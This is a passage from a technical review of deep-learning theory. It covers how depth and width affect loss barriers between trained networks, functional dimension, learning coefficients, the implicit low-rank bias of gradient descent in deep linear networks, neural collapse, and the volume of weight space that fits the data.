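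They searched for the right order with simulated annealing, which tries random changes. It removed the barrier entirely for some MNIST networks with up to four hidden layers, but in general helped little as layers were added. In a control experiment, they shuffled the neurons of a single trained network. The barriers between the shuffled copies grew with depth almost exactly as those between separately trained networks did. For VGG and residual networks, the search could not remove the barriers between shuffled copies either, although undoing the shuffle would have, so its failure doesn't show that deep networks can't be matched. The strong growth of barriers with depth had therefore been shown only for unmatched networks, and it was still unclear how much of it would remain after good matching.

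Better matching reduced the barriers considerably. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports that the barrier between residual networks with 20 layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-10, fell to zero when the networks were wide enough, but not at the standard width. *REPAIR* (2022) identified another cause of the barriers. The average of two imperfectly matched neurons varies less than either neuron, so the signals in the averaged network fade from layer to layer. Rescaling the signals to their normal spread cut the barrier between two matched 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet from 76% to 20%. Part of the handicap of depth therefore comes from a fading signal that is easy to correct, although the corrected networks no longer lie exactly on the straight line between the original two.

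Width has the opposite effect to depth throughout this work. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) sums up the earlier experiments as showing smaller barriers in wider networks, "with a detrimental effect of big depth". *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the barrier falls with width even without matching neurons, and that the similarity between matched neurons hardly changes, so better matching isn't the reason. On ImageNet the barrier shrank with width but stayed large.

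The single-valley conjecture is also unproven for trained deep networks. Entezari and colleagues proved a version for networks with one hidden layer and random weights, but with ten inputs the layer must become about 17 million times wider to halve their bound on the error. Most experiments match only two networks at a time. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that this is weaker than finding one order of neurons for each network that suits all the others at once. It gives only early evidence, from sets of three networks, that great width might also make this stronger matching possible.

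### Directions that change nothing

Around a solution, some small changes to the weights alter the network's function and others don't. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the functional dimension as the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. Rescaling removes one direction for each hidden neuron, so the functional dimension can't exceed the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with five inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output without a bias has 95 weights, so its functional dimension is at most 80.

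A network that falls short of this maximum has hidden symmetries, which are symmetries other than reordering and rescaling. These became more common with depth in the 2023 experiments on random weights. Besides neurons that never switch on, Grigsby and colleagues list other causes that also need at least two hidden layers. If two neurons in successive layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may also flatten a detail that an earlier layer built, so the weights that produced the detail no longer matter.

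They suspect that depth makes these accidents more common because neuron activity varies more in deeper networks. However, depth doesn't make them inevitable. They proved that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, weight space always contains a region of positive volume with no hidden symmetries.

A solution set depends on the network's outputs on the training examples, not on the whole function it computes. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) studies the batch functional dimension, which counts the independent ways that small changes to the weights can alter the outputs on a given set of inputs. Locally, the dimension of the set of weights that give the same outputs is the number of weights minus the batch functional dimension. On MNIST the batch functional dimension fell during training, so training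 moved towards weights that can change in more directions without altering those outputs. The experiments varied network width and task difficulty, so they don't show whether depth strengthens the effect.

The rank of the Hessian gives a similar count for the loss. At a minimum, it is the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived it for deep linear networks. At a solution with zero error, and with weight matrices of full rank, it is

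$$q\,(r+K-q),$$

where $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, $K$ is the number of outputs and $q$ is the smallest of $r$, $K$ and the hidden widths. The number of layers doesn't appear.

With 784 inputs that vary in every direction and ten outputs, the rank is 7,840 as long as no hidden layer has fewer than ten neurons. Every other direction is flat. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 79,400 weights, not counting biases, so 71,560 directions are flat. Adding three more hidden layers of 100 neurons raises this number to 101,560, but widening the single hidden layer to 138 neurons raises it to 101,732. Depth therefore adds flat directions only because it adds weights. Cooper's theorem leads to the same conclusion for networks with smooth nonlinearities.

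At random weights, before training, the Hessian's rank grows with depth, but much more slowly than the number of weights. In the example, each extra layer of 100 neurons adds 10,000 weights but only 1,900 to the rank. Singh and colleagues found that the formula for linear networks also works well for a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons. They reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002% by keeping only as many directions as the formula predicts.

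### The learning coefficient

Counting flat directions doesn't capture how a valley can widen at some points, as it would where two roads cross. The learning coefficient accounts for this. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function. For small $\varepsilon$, the volume of the weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. At an ordinary minimum, $\lambda$ is half the rank of the Hessian. Where the valley widens, $\lambda$ is smaller, so the volume shrinks more slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases.

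In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for deep linear networks of any shape. The table gives the formula's values for networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten neurons in each hidden layer. Each column is for a different rank of the matrix the network has to learn.

| Hidden layers | Rank 0 (output always zero) | Rank 5 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
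| 2 | 33.5 | 46 | 50 |
| 9 or more | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |

When the target is as complex as the network allows, depth does not change the coefficient, in line with the formula of Singh and colleagues. When the target is simpler, it falls with depth and then levels off. For the rank-0 target, making the standard 100 times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of about $10^{100}$ with no hidden layer, $10^{75}$ with one and $10^{55}$ with nine. The formula describes how fast the volume shrinks, not how large it is to begin with.

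In theory, this affects performance on new data. Watanabe showed that if predictions average over all weights in proportion to how well they fit $n$ training examples, the expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is about $\lambda/n$. Gradient descent picks a single setting of the weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. For nonlinear networks, researchers mostly have to estimate $\lambda$ numerically.

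Wide hidden layers can cancel this advantage. With the rank-0 target, the coefficient is 50 again at every depth if every hidden layer has at least 20 neurons, as many as the input and output combined. In linear networks, depth helps in this way only if the target has a lower rank than the layers allow and the hidden layers are not too wide.

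## From 2017: why deep networks favour low-rank solutions

The learning coefficient measures how much room surrounds the solutions to a task, but training ends at only one of them. From 2017, theorists studied which solution gradient descent reaches when many fit the data equally well. Its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. In linear networks, they found a bias towards low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero singular values, and adding layers strengthened it.

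### The nuclear norm

Much of this work used matrix completion, in which we know some entries of a table, such as people's ratings of films, and have to fill in the rest. Infinitely many completions fit the known entries. But if a few patterns, such as a taste for comedies, explain most of the ratings, the true table has roughly low rank, and a method that prefers low rank can find it.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied the closely related task of reconstructing a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 weighted sums of its 1,275 independent entries. They wrote the unknown matrix as $UU^\top$, which is a linear network with one hidden layer whose two weight matrices are transposes of each other. $U$ was also 50 by 50, so this form did not require the result to have low rank. Yet gradient descent recovered the matrix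 well when it took small steps and started near zero.

The solutions also had almost the smallest nuclear norm, or sum of singular values, that the measurements allowed. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent always minimises the nuclear norm as the step size and starting weights approach zero. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

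Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended that proof to any number of layers. But their experiments showed that depth made a difference, which it would not if the conjecture were true in general. They hid most entries of a random 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 and trained linear networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 100 neurons to complete it. With many known entries, every network recovered the matrix, as did minimising the nuclear norm. With few, the networks did better than nuclear norm minimisation, and two hidden layers did better than one, though a third made no visible difference.

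In those harder cases the networks' solutions had a higher nuclear norm than necessary but a lower effective rank. Effective rank is a smooth count of the directions a matrix really uses. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

$$\rho=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Four equal singular values give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. Some authors take the exponential, which gives 4 and about 1.2 directions.

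Filling in a table to minimize its nuclear norm does not always minimize its rank. Suppose a two-by-two table has 2 in the top right and bottom left, 1 in the bottom right, and a missing top left entry. Filling in 4 makes the first row twice the second, so the table has rank 1, and its only nonzero singular value is 5. Filling in 1 gives singular values of 3 and 1, so the nuclear norm is 4, the smallest possible, but the rank is 2. A linear network with one hidden layer and tiny random starting weights fills in a number close to 4, which makes the table close to rank 1.

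Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, refuted the conjecture with counterexamples. They also showed that, under some assumptions, gradient descent with one hidden layer and vanishingly small starting weights is greedy. It first fits the data as well as it can with a matrix of rank 1 and raises the rank only if some error remains.

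### How singular values grow

Arora and colleagues explained the effect of depth by tracking the singular values during training. They considered a linear network with $N$ weight matrices whose starting weights are balanced, meaning that neighbouring layers have the same singular values in matching directions. Gradient descent with small steps preserves this balance. Each singular value of the product of the matrices is then $\sigma=s^N$, where $s$ is the corresponding singular value of each layer.

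Let $g$ be the rate at which $\sigma$ would grow in a network with no hidden layer. In the deeper network, a change to one factor has its effect multiplied by the other $N-1$ factors, so each factor grows at the rate $g\,s^{N-1}$. The product grows $N s^{N-1}$ times as fast as each factor, which gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N s^{2N-2}g=N\sigma^{2-2/N}g.$$

This is the matrix version of the formula that Arora, Cohen and Hazan found for networks with one output. The factor $N$ speeds up all singular values equally, but the power of $\sigma$ favours those that are already large. The third column of the table compares singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 when the data pull equally hard on both. The last column follows two singular values that start at 0.01, with the data pulling twice as hard on one as on the other.

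| Hidden layers | $N$ | How much faster 0.1 grows than 0.01 | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 times | 0.505 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 times | 0.100 |
| 2 | 3 | 21.5 times | 0.045 |
| 3 | 4 | 31.6 times | 0.033 |
| No limit | ∞ | 100 times | 0.020 |

If the stronger direction is enough to fit the data, training stops and the weaker one stays small. Adding the first hidden layer makes the largest difference, and each further layer adds less, in line with the completion experiments. Arora and colleagues also saw the pattern on real data, using 10,000 film ratings from MovieLens.

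Smaller starting weights have a similar effect to extra layers. If a network with one hidden layer starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the weaker value has reached only 0.01 when the stronger one reaches 1, lower than at any depth in the table. Arora and colleagues found that shrinking the starting weights pushed networks with one hidden layer towards lower rank, and suggested that they might eventually match deeper ones. That would take starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

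When a network has only one output, the product of its weight matrices is a single row with one nonzero singular value, so the growth law cannot make some singular values grow faster than others. This is consistent with earlier work on linear networks that sort data into two classes, which found the same preferred solution at every depth.

### Two kinds of volume

The preference for low rank also has a geometric description. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (Cohen, Menon and Veraszto, 2022) measures the distance between two product matrices by how far the balanced weights must move to turn one into the other. Changing a small singular value takes a large movement, because the small factors in the other layers dampen the effect of each weight. Small singular values therefore take up more room in weight space than their size suggests.

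For a single singular value, the volume of weight space per unit of $\sigma$ is proportional to $\sigma^{-(1-1/N)}$. With no hidden layer, the range from 0.1 to 1 contains ten times as much volume as the range from 0.01 to 0.1. With one hidden layer it contains 3.2 times as much, with two it contains 2.2 times as much, and in the limit of infinite depth the two ranges contain equal volumes. For whole matrices, an extra factor lowers the density where singular values are nearly equal, but the density still grows without limit as a singular value approaches zero.

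Cohen and colleagues proposed that training from small weights is biased towards regions of high volume. They tested this in simulations with small matrices, using tasks with several low-rank solutions. Training reached only the solutions with the most volume around them. In another task every available matrix had the same rank, so a preference for low rank could not predict the outcome, but the outcomes still clustered where the volume was greatest. Volume was therefore a better predictor than rank in these examples, though this does not prove that gradient descent follows volume.

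Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, calculated a different volume, that of all the balanced weights that produce one particular matrix $X$. Without the restriction to balanced weights this volume would be infinite, since one layer can grow while the next shrinks. They call its logarithm the entropy of $X$. For square layers and an invertible $X$ with distinct singular values, it is

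$$S(X)=\text{constant}+\frac12\sum_{i<j}\log\frac{s_i^{2N}-s_j^{2N}}{s_i^2-s_j^2},$$

where $s_i=\sigma_i^{1/N}$ is the factor that each layer contributes to $\sigma_i$, and the constant depends on the depth and width but not on $X$. With one hidden layer, each fraction simplifies to $\sigma_i+\sigma_j$, so for two-by-two matrices the volume depends only on the nuclear norm. With more layers, this volume favours equal singular values. At nine hidden layers, a two-by-two matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has about 1.7 times the volume of one whose singular values approach 2 and 0.

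The entropy therefore disfavours low rank. In *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025) added the entropy as a reward to losses that depend only on the singular values, such as the sum of their squares. They proved that all singular values are equal at the best solutions. For networks with complex weights, the entropy formula in *On the Entropy Formula for Real, Complex, and Quaternionic Deep Linear Networks* (Contreras, Nahas and Kotwal, 2026) has a further term that falls to minus infinity as any singular value approaches zero.

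The results are consistent because they measure different volumes. The entropy measures how many weight settings give one exact matrix, while Cohen and colleagues measured how much room a range of matrices takes up. Menon and Yu's geometric results let us multiply the two to get the total volume of balanced weights. As one singular value approaches zero, the entropy's contribution levels off while the other factor grows without limit, so balanced weights are still densest near low rank, relative to the ordinary volume of matrices.

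Menon and Yu conjecture that when many matrices fit the data, the entropy determines which one training with a little noise reaches. The conjecture remains open for matrix completion, where the theorem of Chen and colleagues does not apply because the loss depends on individual entries. Menon and Yu describe the training process as difficult to analyse even for two-by-two matrices.

### What random weights favour

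The growth law describes gradient descent, but some of the preference for low rank exists before training. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh et al. (2023) drew 4,096 random settings of the weights for networks with between 1 and 16 weight layers of 32 neurons. They fed each network 256 random inputs and calculated the effective rank of the table of similarities between its features. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks, with and without ReLU.

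*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) shows how strong this effect can be in linear networks. In a product of many random matrices of the same width, the squared singular values behave roughly like random numbers between 0 and 1 raised to the power of the number of matrices. With 50 matrices, the median is about $0.5^{50}$, or $10^{-15}$, while the top 2% are above $0.98^{50}$, or 0.36. A product of 50 matrices of width 1,000 therefore has only about 20 singular values that aren't negligible. In general, this number is about the width divided by the depth.

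Huh and colleagues conjectured that a larger share of a deeper network's weight space gives low-rank features, and that this is why training finds them. In their experiments, deeper networks had lower effective ranks even after reaching zero training error. Low rank also appeared with optimisers that work very differently from gradient descent, including an evolutionary method and random search. The networks' initial rank had little effect on their final rank.

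The conjecture concerns all weights, but only those that fit the data matter for a given task. Hanin and Zlokapa calculated the Bayesian evidence exactly for linear networks with one output, more inputs than training examples and normally distributed random weights. The evidence is the probability density that random weights give to the correct training outputs. When the network must fit the data exactly, it corresponds to the volume of the solution set.

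For wide networks the evidence grows with

$$\frac{\text{hidden layers}\times\text{training examples}}{\text{width}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, a width of 100,000 and ten hidden layers, the depth times the number of examples divided by the width is only 0.1, so the effect needs either great depth or a lot of data. When the width is proportional to the number of examples, the evidence is highest at a depth proportional to the width. Networks much shallower than this have exponentially less evidence. This result applies to wide layers, whereas extra layers reduced the volume in chains of single weights.

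The training data determine a network's overall weights only in the directions that the training inputs span. Without hidden layers, random weights in the other directions are independent of the data. When there are hidden layers, all the overall weights share the random factors of later layers, so large weights in the spanned directions make large weights elsewhere more likely. Depth thus lets the network learn the right scale for its predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

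This advantage is unrelated to low rank, since a network with one output has rank 1 at most. It also doesn't strictly require depth. Hanin and Zlokapa proved that a shallow network makes the same predictions as an infinitely deep one if we tune the variance of its random weights to the data, which the infinitely deep network doesn't need.

### Classifiers with many classes

Networks that sort inputs into many classes have many outputs, so rank matters again. Late in training, their last hidden layer usually reaches a state called neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up at nearly the same point and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle. With $K$ classes, the arrangement has rank $K-1$.

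Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, asked whether neural collapse is still the best arrangement in deep networks. They modelled the last layers of a classifier as a linear network and trained its input features along with its weights, without weight decay. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so the weights never stop growing. Training then favours arrangements that give a large margin for weights of a given size. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the others.

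Low-rank matrices have an advantage when we multiply many of them. Scale each matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1. If it has $r$ equal nonzero singular values, each is $1/\sqrt r$, so spreading the same total over more directions makes each one smaller, and every multiplication shrinks it again. With $L$ hidden layers, the size of the scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) is $r^{-L/2}$. Compared with an arrangement of rank $r$, neural collapse therefore gives scores whose size is

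$$\left(\frac{K-1}{r}\right)^{-L/2}$$

times as large. With ten classes, rank 2 and ten hidden layers, this is $4.5^{-5}$, or about 1 in 1,845.

Rank-2 solutions have larger scores, but neural collapse separates the classes better. At rank 2, the best arrangement places ten classes around a circle, only 36 degrees apart. For scores of equal size, its margin is about 12 times smaller than that of neural collapse. With one hidden layer, its larger scores raise its margin to only 0.17 times that of neural collapse. This ratio rises to 0.77 with three hidden layers, 1.6 with four and about 150 with ten.

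Arrangements of intermediate rank can become better than neural collapse at smaller depths. Garrod and colleagues proved that neural collapse is not the best solution with two hidden layers and at least six classes, or with three or more hidden layers and at least four classes. In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry conditions, the best arrangement is the circle. When they trained such networks on ten classes, the effective rank of the scores fell as they added layers.

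In these cases neural collapse is still a local optimum, and networks often still converge to it. Garrod and colleagues attribute this partly to width. In a very wide network, random starting weights make the singular values nearly equal, so no direction starts out much stronger than the others, and early training moves towards neural collapse. Extra width therefore counteracts the effect of extra depth.

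Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, had already found better solutions than neural collapse in networks with ReLU and weight decay. For ten classes, they used five directions, which form exactly ten pairs, and represented each class by a different pair. The intermediate layers then need rank 5 instead of 10, and the last ReLU restores the full rank. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, gradient descent also found solutions of very low rank, especially with strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers. The opposite settings led to higher ranks and often to neural collapse.

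A lower training loss does not make low-rank solutions better classifiers. Classes 36 degrees apart are easier to confuse than classes spread evenly in nine dimensions, and the larger scores only make the network more confident. Garrod and colleagues suggest that low-rank solutions may therefore overfit more, although this is an inference from the geometry. If they are right, the low-rank bias that helps with matrix completion could hurt classification.

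### Nonlinear networks

The growth law depends on neighbouring layers staying balanced, with matching singular values. Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, showed that this matching does not hold in general for fully connected ReLU layers. They proved a bias towards low rank only when a ReLU network ends in several linear layers, and only for those layers.

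Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, found that when a network has few outputs and a smooth activation function, gradient descent makes nearly all its changes to a hidden layer's weights within a fixed set of directions, about twice as many as there are outputs. With 32 inputs and four classes, that is 8 directions out of 32. The concentration was noticeably weaker with ReLU. Their experiments included deep networks, but their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. The number of directions depends on the number of outputs, so this kind of low rank doesn't need depth.

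The clearest nonlinear result about depth itself concerns weight decay, which favours functions that need only small weights. In a linear network with $L$ weight matrices, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by $L$, is the sum of $\sigma^{2/L}$ over the singular values $\sigma$ of the matrices' product. With two weight matrices, this sum is 100 for a product with one singular value of 100, and 2 for a product with two singular values of 1. With 20 weight matrices, the sums are 1.58 and 2, so weight decay now favours the rank-1 product, even though it is far larger. As $L$ grows, the term for each nonzero singular value approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank.

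Jacot (2022) proved a similar limit for ReLU and related networks in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*. As depth grows, the smallest squared weight norm that can represent a function, divided by the number of layers, ends up between two generalisations of rank. The lower bound is the largest rank of any of the function's linear pieces. The upper bound, the bottleneck rank, is the smallest number of intermediate values from which the output can still be computed. A deep network can compress its input to $k$ values, carry them through many layers with a squared weight norm of $k$ per layer, and then expand them into the output. The compressing and expanding layers add a fixed amount to the total, so their contribution to the per-layer average shrinks as depth increases.

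Too much depth can then be harmful, because a nonlinear function of rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It can project the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then draw a jagged curve through the correct outputs. Jacot proved that in sufficiently deep networks the best solutions under weight decay have approximately rank 1, even if the true function has a higher rank. Fitting more training examples with a jagged curve requires larger weights, so there should be a range of depths at which the network recovers the true rank. This range grows with the amount of data. The theorem describes the best solutions, which gradient descent may not find.

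In one experiment by Huh and colleagues, networks of several depths all reached zero training error, but those with four or eight weight layers did better on new data than shallower or deeper ones. In another, deep ReLU networks failed to fit high-rank linear functions that shallower networks fitted perfectly. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings without closing this gap, but a better optimiser might.

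## From 2018: how much of weight space fits the data

The preference for low rank comes partly from gradient descent and partly from random weights. Starting in 2018, researchers in Oxford argued that random weights explain most of the success of networks that have more weights than training examples. If most of the weight settings that fit the training data compute good functions, any training method that fits the data will probably find a good one. Depth could then help by making good settings a larger share of those that fit.

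### What random weights compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a ReLU network small enough for them to count the functions it computes. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) such lists. The network can compute almost all of them. If random weights made them all equally likely, ten billion random settings would almost certainly all give different functions.

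Some functions came up repeatedly. In a sample of ten billion weight settings, the $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the most common one came up about 1.1% of the time. If this formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by how well a compression algorithm could shorten the list of 128 answers. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 shortens a lot, while a random list hardly shortens at all. Every common function had low complexity, in line with a bound from information theory,

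$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$, $K(f)$ is its approximate complexity, and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. The idea behind the bound is that at most $2^k$ functions can have a probability of $2^{-k}$ or more. We can therefore describe any of them by its position in a ranking by probability, which takes about $k$ bits. So a likely function always has a short description. The bound would also hold if all functions were equally likely, so it doesn't prove that networks favour simple functions. The experiment provides the evidence for that.

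This bias carries over to the solution set. A function $f$ that fits the training set $S$ takes up a share $P(f)/P(S)$ of the solution set's volume, where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit $S$. When the true function is simple, simple functions that fit the data take up most of this volume. The bias doesn't help when the true function is complex, and the trained networks did badly on such functions.

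$P(S)$ is also the volume of the solution set when the standard is zero training errors. For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. A standard theorem then limits the expected error $\varepsilon$ of a fitting network drawn at random. With $m$ training examples and a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

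$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

With 10,000 MNIST images in two categories, the limit on the error of a convolutional network with four hidden layers was 13.4%, while trained networks had an error of 2.3%. Working backwards, a limit of 13.4% corresponds to a $P(S)$ of roughly $10^{-620}$. That is a tiny part of weight space, but it is far larger than the probability of guessing all 10,000 labels correctly by tossing a coin, which is about $10^{-3010}$.

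### Simple functions against many complex ones

A network can be more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one and still usually compute a complex one, because there are far more complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it halves the probability of each function, the two effects cancel. But if it cuts that probability by only 40%, each level of complexity is 1.2 times as likely as the level one bit below it, and about 9,100 times as likely as the level fifty bits below it.

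*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by varying the strength of the bias toward simple functions. The experiment used the same 128 inputs and a tanh network with ten layers of 40 neurons, whose bias weakens as the standard deviation of the random weights grows. At a standard deviation of 1, random networks computed functions of all levels of complexity with roughly equal probability. At 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complex functions.

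They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. Training therefore didn't make up for a poor starting distribution, at least in this small problem.

Depth can also weaken the bias towards simple functions. With large weights, a tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which each layer tends to enlarge small differences between inputs. After many layers, two similar inputs can give unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks of several depths on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, stopping when each network fitted its training images perfectly. Test error rose with the size of the initial weights and with the number of layers. In ReLU networks, the size of the weights barely affects this bias. How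 depth changes the probabilities of functions therefore depends on the nonlinearity and on the distribution the weights are drawn from.

### Training compared with sampling

Even if random weights favour good functions, training might favour different ones. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared random weights that fit the data with weights found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They did this a million times from different starting weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in about $10^{30}$ ways. They then drew a million labellings from the Gaussian process, which approximates random weights that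 fit the training set.

The trained networks had an average error of 1.88%, and the sampled ones 1.61%. In both cases, the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability. For most of these, the probabilities under the two methods were within a factor of ten of each other. The two methods also agreed strongly in similar experiments with film reviews and images of clothing.

Trained and sampled networks agreed less when the bias suited the data less well. After Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, trained networks had an error of 13.4% and sampled ones 5.8%. The labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability for sampling but only 24.3% for training. If gradient descent were the main source of good solutions, we would expect the trained networks to have the lower error.

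The comparison relies on infinitely wide networks, in which the hidden layers barely change during training. It therefore leaves out feature learning, which might be where depth matters most. The experiments also didn't vary depth systematically.

### Guess and check

In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling real networks. Their method, guess and check, draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise starts again. The networks it keeps are a fair sample of the solution set, weighted by volume. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among weights that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up far more volume than those that do badly.

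The method is only practical for small training sets, because random guessing labels 16 images from two categories correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues found that sampled versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, did about as well as trained ones. They compared networks with a similar training loss, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights, because scaling up the weights of a network that fits the data would otherwise lower its loss.

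*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a wide range for LeNet. A network with such large weights gives large outputs, so its loss is nearly zero as soon as it classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and training stops early. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change how a ReLU network without biases classifies an image.

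Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, trained networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and sampled ones 82.8%. With the standard initialization for ReLU networks, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of the sampled ones stayed about the same.

They also started gradient descent from 500 sampled networks that already fitted the 16 images. Further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. Much better solutions therefore existed, but random sampling seldom found them because mediocre solutions filled most of the solution set's volume on this task.

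### Width and depth in the sampled networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using two categories at a time and up to 32 training images. Trained networks improved as width increased, but sampled networks hardly changed, and neither did the chance that random weights fit the data. The benefit of width therefore came from training.

The depth experiment started with a network with four hidden layers and repeatedly removed the largest layer until one was left. More layers lowered the chance of fitting the data, so depth shrank the solution set, as it does in chains of single weights. The sampled solutions were also less accurate on average. With more layers, trained networks kept their accuracy on easy pairs of digits, such as 0 and 7, but lost some on harder ones, such as 3 and 5. A fully connected network and a small residual network showed the same pattern.

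The number of weights also changed, from 198 with one hidden layer to 4,753 with four in the MNIST version of LeNet. This change probably doesn't explain the result by itself, since varying the width from 269 to 43,746 weights had little effect on sampled networks. But removing a layer changes the sizes of the layers that remain next to each other, so depth was not the only difference.

Because trained and sampled networks followed similar trends, Peleg and Hein attributed the harm from depth to the architecture rather than to training. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks are known to do well with enough data. They suspect that sampled deep networks would too, but guess and check isn't feasible with that many examples. An experiment with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7 gave the same trends.

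### A case where depth makes sampling work

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a problem they could analyse exactly. Like Gunasekar and colleagues, they reconstructed a low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Some of their networks had a nonlinearity between the weight matrices. A network performs well if it also gets the weighted sums outside the training data right.

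They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, a network found by guess and check does no better on unseen sums than one drawn without looking at the data. This holds if the nonlinearity is symmetric about zero, as tanh is, or if there is none. Gradient descent provably recovers the matrix at any width in the linear case with one hidden layer, given suitable measurements and very small starting weights. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first proven case in which gradient descent does better than guess and check.

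More depth has the opposite effect. If the network is linear and the true matrix has rank 1, a sampled network that fits the data does badly on unseen sums with a probability that shrinks at least as fast as one divided by the number of layers.

The two-by-two table shows why. Its top right and bottom left entries are 2, its bottom right entry is 1, and its top left entry is missing. In a very wide network, the entries of the product are almost independent random numbers, so the three known entries don't help predict the fourth. In a very deep network, the product almost always has nearly rank 1, by bounds that Boris Hanin and Grigoris Paouris proved for products of random matrices. The missing entry must then be close to 4, apart from the overall scale.

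Alexander and colleagues tested both results on 5-by-5 matrices of rank 1, using 15 weighted sums of the 25 entries. Sampled networks with one hidden layer got worse as they became wider, until they did no better than chance. Sampled networks with a fixed width of five improved as the number of hidden layers rose to nine, and approached the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. The same happened with tanh and with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

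The theorem about depth assumes a true matrix of rank 1, and products of many random matrices tend towards rank 1. If the true matrix had a higher rank, this tendency would presumably make good solutions rarer. Unlike the theorem about width, the theorem about depth also assumes that the random weights are rescaled so that their product always has size 1.

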